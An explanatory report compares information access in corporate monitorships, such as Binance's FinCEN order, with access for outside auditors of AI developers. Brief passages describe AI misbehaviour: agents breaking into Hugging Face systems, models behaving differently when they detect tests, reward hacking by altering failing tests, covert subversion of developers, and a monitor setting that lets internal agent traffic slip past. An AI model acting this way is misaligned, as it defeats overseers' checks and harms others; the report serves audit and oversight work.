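# Access to information in corporate monitorships and in audits of AI models

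## What monitors and AI auditors do, and why both depend on access

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who reviews whether a company is keeping the promises it made to settle a criminal or civil case, and who reports the findings to the government or a court. The company usually pays the monitor. For example, after a bank settles a money-laundering case, a former prosecutor with a team of accountants may spend two or three years checking that its branches screen their customers. An AI auditor, which some sources call an evaluator or assessor, is an outside body that checks an AI developer's models, practices or claims, such as a claim that a chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud. The two occupations have separate histories, but both depend on access because nearly everything they need to examine belongs to the company under review.

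### How a company comes to have a monitor

Most American guidance on monitors developed around two kinds of criminal settlement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but postpone the prosecution, and they drop the charge if the company meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the parties keep the agreement between themselves instead of filing it with a court.

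A monitor may also be appointed after a guilty plea, and the court can then have a part in the choice. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) allows the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to pick the monitor in some cases and only to recommend a candidate to the court or the probation office in others. A monitor can also work under a consent decree, which is a settlement of a civil suit that a judge turns into an order and then supervises. *Independent Monitor files 18th Semiannual Report detailing CPD consent decree progress* (News 5 Cleveland, 2026) describes the monitoring of Cleveland's police force, which has been under a decree since 2015. Finally, a regulator can settle its own case with an agency order that requires an outside reviewer to report to the agency.

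The monitorship agreement consists of the settlement terms, the monitor's work plan and the engagement letter. It sets out the monitor's mandate, access and reporting requirements. Similarly, a house buyer's contract and the surveyor's letter of appointment determine which rooms the surveyor may enter and which floorboards they may lift.

Before 2008, federal prosecutors arranged monitorships without formal guidance from the Justice Department. Critics complained of high fees, wide powers and the frequent choice of former prosecutors, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2008). Former Attorney General John Ashcroft had a contract worth up to about $52 million to monitor Zimmer Holdings, a maker of artificial knees and hips. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor often sat in on board meetings and eventually recommended firing the chief executive and the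 general counsel. In March 2008, just before a congressional hearing, Acting Deputy Attorney General Craig Morford issued nine principles on how to select monitors, what they should do and for how long. These principles, set out in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), are still the basis of the Department's rules.

The principle most relevant to access is independence. A monitor is not an employee or agent of the company or the government, and the company may not take legal advice from the monitor. The monitor may talk to the government at his or her own discretion and may write periodic reports to both sides. If the company declines a recommendation, the government should learn of the decision and the company's reasons. The settlement should also list the kinds of newly discovered misconduct that the monitor must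 report directly to the government, and leave other kinds to the monitor's judgement. Morford favours bypassing the company where, for instance, senior management is involved or public safety is at risk. A company deciding what to show its monitor therefore has to assume that the material may reach the government.

The Morford memo also says that a monitor's duties should go no further than reducing the risk that the same misconduct recurs. Those duties don't include investigating the past, although a monitor may need to understand it to judge whether the reforms work. A company can therefore refuse a search through ten years of email about old bribes, but the monitor can still ask for the messages that explain which control failed.

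### Limits in current policy

The Criminal Division, which has handled many of the Justice Department's large corporate cases, rewrote its own rules in May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, incorporates the Morford principles, applies to guilty pleas as well, and tells prosecutors to weigh four things before they require a monitor:

- the risk that a crime with a significant effect on US interests will recur
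- whether a regulator already provides enough oversight
- how well the compliance programme works at the time of the settlement
- whether the company can test and update that programme by itself

If a monitor is still necessary, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, a standing committee votes, and the Office of the Deputy Attorney General makes the final decision. The company must certify that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends; Morford had asked for one year.

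The company still pays the monitor, but the costs are more tightly controlled. The settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, then a new estimate before each phase, and may not start the phase until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. The company, monitor and prosecutors must meet together at least twice a year. These cost rules also affect access, because a monitor who wants to read another hundred thousand emails needs an approved budget to do so.

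The larger change is in how often the Justice Department requires a monitor. Galeotti's companion memorandum of the same day, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025), reserves monitors for companies that would not reform without "such heavy-handed intervention" and announces a review of every existing monitorship. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that some ended early and others continued. Tonolli found no monitors in the Fraud Section's 2025 corporate settlements. A Department-wide policy followed in March 2026. It rules out monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Companies that narrowly miss those conditions will normally avoid a monitor too, according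 to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*.

Government staff are also taking on work that overlaps with a monitor's. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement* reports an October 2026 directive that gives a section of the Justice Department's new Fraud Division primary responsibility for judging whether companies comply with their settlements. Monitorships give AI auditors three decades of practice to use as precedent, but federal prosecutors now use monitors sparingly.

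### What an AI auditor checks

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announces a non-profit research institute for AI auditing. The paper defines auditing as work in which outsiders use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify what developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. By that definition, testing only the public product falls short of an audit. Practice is still unsettled. Brundage regards the first standard from a new forum of evaluators as an early "bronze standard", and lists as open questions when developers should tell auditors about training, whether those conversations should happen on site, and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Under one arrangement, the embedded evaluator, an AI auditor's staff work inside the developer for a period with access to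 internal systems, as an accountant may work in a client's finance department at the end of the year.

Suppose a hospital group buys its supplies through an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. An auditor has to establish whether the agent obeys the law. The natural first step is to build a mock purchasing system and give the agent several hundred orders, including some where breaking the law would get a better price. The auditor then counts the violations.

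If the auditor finds a violation, it shows that the agent can break the law. A clean result is harder to interpret, because several explanations would produce the same outputs. The agent may reliably obey the law. A separate filter may have blocked its unlawful messages, and a customer who runs the model without the filter would lose that protection. The agent may have noticed signs that the orders were a test and behaved more carefully than it would with real suppliers. Or the test orders may not have included the situation that triggers a violation.

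Legality can also depend on facts that the answer does not contain. A purchase at the lowest price can look proper even if the agent showed one bidder's sealed offer to another, and in real use only the stored record of the agent's messages would reveal that. Similarly, under the Morford memorandum, monitors assess whether a company has effectively implemented its compliance programme as well as adopted one, and the compliance manual can show only that the company adopted it.

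### The kinds of access

A model's internals, which lie behind its outputs, are its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its activations (the values it computes while it runs) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each number would affect the result). They are roughly like the engine and wiring of a used car, and an auditor's options are fairly similar to a careful buyer's.

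| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | The car buyer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | A test drive |
| Grey-box | Also see some inner quantities, such as selected activations or token probabilities (how likely the model rated each next fragment of text) | A test drive with a diagnostic reader plugged in |
| White-box | Examine or use weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further) | Opening the engine, changing parts and driving again |
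| Outside-the-box | Read records about the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and deployment details | The service history and the factory's fault reports |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor may have a full set of records and still only be able to type questions into the model.

Checkpoints and deployment logs also come up in nearly every negotiation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. It matters because the version an auditor tests in March may not be the one the hospital runs in June. Deployment logs are records of what users asked a model, what it answered and what actions it took.

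### Why the company may hold material back

Companies under a monitor have legal grounds for withholding some information. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential the communications in which they seek legal advice, such as an email in which a sales director asks the company's lawyer whether a gift to a customs officer counts as a bribe. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect litigation, such as the lawyer's notes from interviews conducted after the gift has been discovered. It is weaker than the privilege, and a court may set it aside if an opponent shows enough need.

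Waiver is the loss of the privilege, usually by showing the material to an outsider. A sales director who forwards the lawyer's answer to a supplier, for example, has probably caused a waiver. A privilege log lists the documents a company is withholding and the ground for withholding each, without revealing their content ("4 May, email, sales director to counsel, request for legal advice"). A blocking statute forbids sending certain information to foreign authorities or proceedings, so an employee abroad who sends a local bank record to an American prosecutor may commit an offence in the country where they work.

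Waiver of privilege is a particular worry with monitors because they are outsiders and, as Morford insists, not the company's lawyers. If a company shows its monitor privileged advice, people suing the company may later be able to demand the same advice.

AI developers have other good reasons for caution. A thief can copy weights like any other file, logs hold customers' private conversations, and rivals want to know how a model was trained. But companies can also give such reasons in bad faith. A company can label an embarrassing email a request for legal advice, or cite security to keep an auditor away from test results that contradict its advertising, and the reviewer often cannot tell whether the reason is genuine without seeing the material. Brundage gives an example of a partial solution, a tool for grading the quality of benchmarks (standard tests of a model). An auditor with inside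 access could apply it to a developer's internal tests and vouch for their quality without publishing their contents.

### What stands behind a request

A monitor usually arrives after misconduct that the company has admitted or a court has found. The company agreed to the monitor while facing possible prosecution, and it cannot easily back out. Under the Morford principles, the government may hold rejected recommendations against the company when deciding whether it has honoured the settlement, and most settlements should let the government extend the monitorship.

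A judge who supervises a monitorship can also hold people in contempt of court. ProPublica's *Court Inquiry Denounces “Disturbing Pattern” of Violations at Arizona’s Largest Sheriff’s Office* reports that a federal court held Joe Arpaio in criminal contempt for defying its orders while he was sheriff of Maricopa County, though President Trump later pardoned him. The strength of a monitor's backing depends on who controls it. By May 2025 the Criminal Division had ended several corporate agreements early on its own, whereas the city of Cleveland and the Justice Department had to ask a judge to end the police decree, even though both wanted it to end.

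Most AI audits so far depend on the developer's consent. Except where a few statutes apply, a developer that refuses a request at worst breaches a contract, and the auditor can do little except record the refusal or quit. Brundage proposes adding legal protection for auditors who report unwelcome findings, pressure from insurers and large customers, and an oversight body that could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. Auditors can also depend on the companies they test for the means of testing. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered Brundage's institute credits for using their models. Companies also pay for their corporate monitors, but under the 2025 memorandum a prosecutor approves the budget.

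Consent alone also doesn't settle how far an audit should go. In a monitorship, the past offence roughly sets the scope of the review, since every request has to relate to preventing a repeat. An audit of an agent that nobody has accused of anything has no offence to set its scope. If the auditor asks the hospital's supplier for six months of deployment logs, the agreement between them is the only basis for judging whether that is too much.

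## Agreeing which documents and systems the reviewer may see

A reviewer new to a company does not know which files it keeps, so the access agreement has to cover material the reviewer cannot yet name. The parties can give the reviewer a general right to anything relevant to the job, with stated exceptions, or list what the company will hand over. Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, accepted a general right in its 2023 settlements with the US government. The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026 are closer to lists.

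### Two access clauses for one company

Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion to end parallel investigations by the Justice Department and three other agencies, including the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that polices money laundering. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023), Binance reported none of the hundreds of thousands of potentially suspicious transactions that passed through its exchange. During the investigation it often produced documents late or incomplete, and it would not fully answer basic questions about its remaining American customers. FinCEN therefore had good reason to write the access terms carefully.

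Binance's guilty plea with the Justice Department and its settlement with the Treasury both required a monitor. When the Justice Department imposes a monitor, it usually sets out the monitor's powers in an attachment to the settlement. Binance's attachment requires it to give the monitor access to "all information, documents, records, facilities and employees as reasonably requested", according to a summary by John Reed Stark, a former head of internet enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in The Daily Hodl (2023).

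The Treasury attachment covers the same five classes of material and adds much more detail. Binance must cooperate fully, and the monitor may take any steps it believes may be reasonably necessary to be fully informed about Binance's programmes against money laundering and sanctions breaches. Binance may limit access only on grounds of privilege, work-product protection or conflict with other law, which later sections discuss. It must also explain to the monitor any local data protection or labour law that affects a request.

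The five classes overlap, which leaves Binance little room to argue that something belongs to none of them. A chat message is a document or a record. The number of accounts opened last month from American addresses is information, even if no document contains it until someone queries a database. The government's announcement, published by the IRS, describes access to Binance's "books, records, and systems" for five years. The access clause does not mention systems, but another paragraph of the attachment has the monitor observe selected systems on site, including those that screen transactions.

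The clause also names one subject, Binance's sale of its Russian business to CommEx. Binance might otherwise have argued that a business it no longer owned was not the monitor's concern.

Binance's duty is weaker for people it does not control. It must use its "best efforts" to provide access to former employees, vendors, agents, consultants and contractors. Binance can tell a current compliance officer to attend a meeting, but it can only ask a former one. A supplier of identity-checking software may refuse to open its records unless its contract with Binance requires it to. A monitor who expects to need those records should check the contract early.

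The order also requires Binance to keep for six years the records that show its compliance. This matters because a reviewer with a right of access still cannot see records that the company has deleted.

### What "reasonably requested" and "within the mandate" do

The Treasury clause grants access "as requested", without the word "reasonably". Suppose the monitor suspects that the team serving Binance's largest customers has delayed closing American accounts, and asks for every chat message any employee has sent since 2018. Under the Justice Department's wording, Binance can object that the request is unreasonable. The two sides would probably settle on messages from that team and the compliance officers it dealt with, for the months around each closure.

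Under the Treasury's wording, Binance would have to argue that the messages fall outside the mandate or that some law forbids handing them over. The monitor may take only steps that it considers reasonably necessary, so it is the monitor who first decides whether the messages are needed. The practical difference may still be small, since few monitors want to read several million messages.

The mandate therefore sets the main limit. FinCEN defines it in four parts:

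- whether Binance keeps the terms of the Treasury order, so as to reduce the risk of a repeat
- how effectively it complies with the relevant provisions of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering
- whether senior management is committed to the compliance programmes and carries them out
- whether Binance keeps its settlements with the other agencies, including the plea agreement

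Each part describes a purpose, so a document falls inside the mandate if it helps the monitor judge one of these matters. Records of the delayed closures clearly qualify, because the order requires the monitor to assess whether the chief executive's office or the large-customer team can override compliance decisions. The code that blocks visitors by location also qualifies, since the attachment requires the monitor to consider whether customers can get round it by disguising their location. The price Binance paid to sponsor a football club would normally fall outside the mandate, unless the monitor had grounds to think the payment concealed something else.

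The fourth part may matter more than its drafters expected. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported that prosecutors and the company were discussing an end to the Justice Department's monitor requirement. If that requirement ended, the Treasury monitor's mandate would still cover the applicable terms of the plea.

The order treats Binance's past violations separately. The monitor relies where possible on what Binance provides about them and runs its own inquiry only if the mandate requires it, as the Morford principles recommend. A consultant, whom the monitor proposes and Binance pays, reviews transactions from 2018 to 2022 to find the ones that Binance should have reported. The monitor can use the consultant's findings without doing the search itself.

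### The work plan turns the right into requests

Because a general right of access does not specify what to collect, the monitor sets this out in a written work plan. The plan must describe the planned activities "with reasonable specificity" and include a written request for documents where one is needed.

The timetable is tight. If Binance retained its monitor on 1 March, the first work plan would be due within 60 days, by 30 April. Binance and FinCEN would then have 30 days to comment. The first review must start within 90 days of the monitor's engagement, so the last day for comments would also be the last day for starting work. The first report would be due 90 days later, on 28 August. At least four more reviews follow over the five-year term. The monitor prepares a new plan at least 30 days before each one starts, and Binance and FinCEN have 20 days to comment on it.

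If Binance and the monitor disagree about a work plan, FinCEN decides "in its exclusive discretion". Binance can argue that a request is too broad, but it cannot stop the review by refusing to agree. FinCEN has also suspended $150 million of the penalty, which becomes due if FinCEN finds that Binance has broken its undertakings.

The plan doesn't have to provide for a full inspection of every product and market, because FinCEN expects a risk-based review. The monitor inspects documents, interviews people at mutually convenient times, observes systems at sample sites and tests the compliance programmes. For example, the monitor could take 200 alerts that Binance's staff had closed without a report and check whether the staff were right to close them. If 30 of the closures looked wrong, the monitor would have reason to request a larger sample.

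The monitor may also rely on Binance's own audits, studies and sampling, but only if it is confident in their quality. In practice, the monitor needs further access to judge this, because it can hardly assess an internal audit from the conclusions alone. It will want to see how the auditors chose their sample and perhaps repeat part of the work.

There is little public evidence of how well these terms have worked, because the monitor's reports go to the agencies and normally stay confidential. In April 2026, Senator Blumenthal asked FinCEN for the status of the monitor's reviews, citing recent reporting that Binance had facilitated billions of dollars of sanctions evasion for entities linked to Iran (*Letter from Sen. Blumenthal to FinCEN Director Gacki*, 2026). If those reports are right, a strong access clause either did not expose the problem in time or did not lead anyone to stop it.

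### The promise of employee-like access

AI auditors have mostly had much less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, notes that most outside evaluations have tested models through an external interface. It describes two early exceptions. In March 2026 the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

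At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify traffic from internal agents and become much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider would have been unlikely to ask for that setting by name. At OpenAI, the investigators had to request a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first set. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

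On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, and the chief executives of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document with a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

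"Employee-like" access is ambiguous because employees of an AI developer do not all see the same things. A recruiter cannot open the model weights, and an engineer who works on billing may never see a training run. Charnock and colleagues define it more specifically than either chief executive's pledge did, as reported. They recommend giving an evaluator the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers working on alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions).

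### Anthropic's choice and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic named its first partner six days after the pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. The evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", so that they can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about them and speak to staff. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks.

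The announcement sets a higher standard than a list of files would, but it is not yet an access clause. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Binance's monitor at least has a defined mandate and a procedure for handling disputes over work plans.

Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, although it believes that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR about taking part using METR's own money. METR says that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors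 and staff.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The letter asks for evaluators that are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should also have no other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture's business is helping other firms deploy AI, so whether it meets that last condition depends on what other work it does with Anthropic.

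The letter also asks each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree. It says evaluators should be open about their methods and findings, the terms of the evaluation and the nature of their access. Openness about access is useful because, if an auditor reports no problems in a model's training, a reader needs to know whether the auditor saw all of the training data or a selection.

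Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that its own members are not independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to charitable funding that many of them share and to staff who move between them and the AI industry. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the forum's independence standard cannot deal with the pressure created by the prospect of future access. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient with the current developer.

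His argument applies especially to short engagements. An auditor on a six-week pilot will soon need the developer's agreement for any second round. A monitor with a five-year term does not need the company's goodwill to continue the following year, and Binance is barred from hiring its monitor for two years after the term ends.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed its first embedded agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said publicly that they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but each organisation's access depends on its task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms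 at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, selected researchers | Four months, with a team of six |
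| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks in training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Not stated |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their relevant results, supporting data on model behaviour, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
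| Goodfire | Training runs, to find faults and check alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Not stated |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it a score, or reward, for each attempt at a task. If the scoring is careless, the model can learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, for example by altering a test that its code failed. An auditor who sees only the finished model may miss this, but records of the attempts would show when the behaviour began and whether the rewards encouraged it.

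METR's review is limited to one training run. Within that limit, and within the agreed resources and safety arrangements, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to run. This is somewhat like a corporate monitor's general right of access, but with a narrow scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second, wider METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.

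Transluce's task is like that of a monitor deciding when it can rely on a company's own audits. If OpenAI's alignment tests are sound, other auditors can build on them instead of starting again. Transluce receives the tests and the relevant results, the minimum it needs to judge whether the tests are sound. But it sees only selected models, so it may not be able to tell how well the tests work on the models OpenAI left out.

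Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi considers this close to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

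Apollo's terms contain the most detail about limits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a TechCrunch report that access extends only to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Within those limits, OpenAI may still withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or endangers intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Binance's monitor, by contrast, has a general right of access, limited only by exceptions.

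### What the agreements leave out

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. An engineer may write there that a monitoring tool has been failing all week but never put it in a formal report. A monitor with Binance's terms would not need a separate right to see such messages, since they are records and the tool falls within the mandate.

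Von Arx also objected that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. The published terms are consistent with her count, since they mention conversations with researchers only for Apollo and Transluce. Even those two depend largely on staff OpenAI has approved, as the next section explains.

Another gap, thezvi observes, is that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central task of a corporate monitor. OpenAI could have good tests for deception and still release a model before the tests were finished, and under the November terms none of the four has been asked to look for that.

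Three safety researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed them over alleged improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, so they are not neutral, but they were well placed to see its negotiations with auditors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same level of access as an employee, instead of being hired to do a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

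OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, which is correct and which Anthropic had said in September. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the November terms fell short of "employee-like access", because Altman chose that standard himself. The better defence is that these projects are pilots, which no law required OpenAI to run, and that a company that has never hosted such a team may reasonably want to learn from a few narrow projects first. The strength of that defence will depend on whether the second round is wider.

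### Seven questions for an agreement

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that the parties should settle before an assessment begins. Their paper focuses on how developers use AI inside their own companies, for example when agents write code or run experiments, but only their answer to the first question is specific to such use. The Binance order also settles all seven questions.

| Question | GovAI paper's recommendation | Binance order |
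|---|---|---|
| What may the reviewer examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Compliance programmes, management's commitment and the terms of the settlements |
| How may the reviewer gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | Through documents, interviews, on-site observation and testing |
| How long does the assessment last? | Continuously | Five years, with a possible extension of up to one year |
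| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | In at least five scheduled reviews |
| What terms govern it? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | The order and its attachment |
| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Normally nothing |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and in grave cases eventually a government body | FinCEN, directly if necessary |

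The monitor has the stronger backing, but the GovAI paper goes further on timing and publication. It lists unannounced visits as an option, whereas Binance's monitor holds interviews at mutually convenient times. Continuous access suits audits of AI developers because their systems change often. A bank's rules for checking customers may stay the same for a year, but a developer can retrain an agent or give it new permissions within a week, and a report on the previous version may be out of date.

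The paper's access rule is similar to the one in a monitor's clause. Evaluators should receive any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should explain that reason. Evaluators therefore don't have to prove that a file is important before seeing it.

### Using a safety claim as the mandate

Where an AI audit has no past offence to set its scope, Apollo Research has proposed using the developer's own claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before the OpenAI agreements, suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the result publicly. The paper focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of other goals. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources,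 or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows this design. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

A claim like this could work much like a monitor's mandate. To test whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, an auditor would want deployment logs, incident records, the rules that trigger the monitoring system's alarms, and staff messages about odd behaviour, all of which bear directly on the claim. A claim can also limit what an auditor may request. Apollo would have no grounds to ask for OpenAI's advertising plans, for example, because they are irrelevant to the claim.

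Under the November terms, the claims determine what Apollo studies, but OpenAI has also restricted the models, periods and staff. If a model had tried to disable a safeguard in a month outside the agreed period, Apollo could complete its work correctly and never learn of it. Apollo could then conclude only that it found no attempts in the material it saw, which is a narrower statement than the original claim.

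The list is still substantial. In an earlier argument for outside reviews of training runs, Apollo Research wanted reviewers to see intermediate checkpoints, records of training attempts, training environments, reward signals, datasets and how the developer had responded to warning signs. The pilot covers most of this, at least for the selected models. The response to warning signs is the doubtful item, because records of interventions will show what OpenAI changed after a warning but may not show what its staff considered and rejected.

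### A general right or a list of permitted items

With a list, both sides know before work starts what the security team must prepare, and the developer can check each item for customers' data or trade secrets. A list can also work for a clearly defined question. If Transluce only had to judge whether 50 given tests measure what they are supposed to measure, the tests, their results and a model to run them on might be enough.

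Other fields use such limits even when the stakes are high. Charnock and colleagues mention that international nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. This restriction is easier to accept for a plant whose layout changes slowly than for a developer whose internal systems change every week.

The weakness of a list is that the developer knows what exists and the auditor does not. This matters even if the developer is hiding nothing. At Anthropic, a list of known problems would have omitted the faulty monitoring setting because the company did not know about it. The investigators who used OpenAI's transcripts discovered the limitations of those first supplied only when they started working with them. If their agreement had allowed no further requests, they would have had to stop there.

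A general right also creates risks, because evaluators who can follow a question anywhere will come across more trade secrets, sometimes by accident. A copied set of weights could do more damage than a copied compliance manual. But evaluators can have a broad right to request material without unrestricted access to every system. The GovAI paper combines its broad rule on requests with narrow technical permissions, supervision and records of what evaluators open. European Central Bank inspectors work in a similar way, in secured offices with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

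A monitor's work plan is also largely a list of what the monitor intends to examine, but the monitor writes it, revises it before each review and can add requests as evidence comes in. Binance may comment on the plan, and FinCEN settles any dispute. In OpenAI's pilots, the developer and the assessor have to agree on the scope before the work begins, so either of them can keep an item off the list.

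An AI auditor could adopt much of this procedure without a regulator. Its agreement with the developer could define the auditor's right of access by the claim being examined, let the auditor write the work plan, and require the developer to give a specific reason for each refusal. However, there would be no regulator like FinCEN to settle disputes over the plan.

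## Interviewing employees

Some of what a reviewer needs exists only in employees' memories. For example, a bank's compliance officer may recall her manager telling her over lunch to stop asking about one customer, which no document would show. Employees also know which records exist, so interviewing the right person for an hour can lead to a better document request than reading files for a week. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said in the Boise State Public Radio broadcast that employees "help you find your blind spots".

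### How a monitor conducts an interview

The monitor normally decides whom to interview. Under the Treasury's terms, for example, Binance can argue about the date of an interview but has little basis for offering someone else. Companies sometimes resist, as Apple did when its monitor asked to see senior executives and directors. A later section covers that dispute.

A monitor needs the company's help to choose interviewees well. The monitor can reasonably start by asking for an organisation chart and the names of the people who run each control, and then add some staff the company did not suggest. If the monitor is checking alerts that Binance closed without a report, interviewing the analysts who closed them matters as much as interviewing the head of their team, who may describe the procedure in the manual rather than the one the analysts follow.

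Former employees are harder to reach. For Binance, using "best efforts" to help the monitor interview them means in practice passing on their contact details, asking them to cooperate and confirming that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent it. A monitor appointed under a settlement generally has no power to summon anyone, so a former employee can refuse. Those who agree may speak more freely than current staff because the company no longer controls their pay, but some will have a grievance, so the monitor has to check what they say against other evidence.

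The monitor should explain whom he or she works for before asking any questions. Company lawyers give a similar explanation, known as an Upjohn warning after *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that the company's privilege can cover what employees at any level tell its lawyers. They tell the employee that they represent the company and that the company can choose to disclose the conversation. A monitor's explanation has to go further, because the monitor represents neither the company nor the employee and may repeat the conversation to the government. The monitor can offer to leave names out of the report but should not promise secrecy, since in a team of three even an unattributed remark about the night shift may identify the speaker.

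The parties should also settle who keeps the notes and who may read them. If the company can read the notes, leaving interviewees' names out of the report does little to protect them. Often one member of the monitor's team asks questions while another takes notes. A recording would be more accurate, but it tends to make people cautious. The monitor can reduce the risk of misquoting someone by reading the main points back at the end of the interview.

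### Whether the company's lawyer should attend

Companies have good reason to want their lawyer present at interviews. An employee explaining why the company kept a customer may repeat counsel's advice, and the company could then lose its privilege, as the section on privileged documents explains. A lawyer in the room can stop the employee before that happens. The lawyer can also correct a factual mistake or find a document that the employee only half remembers.

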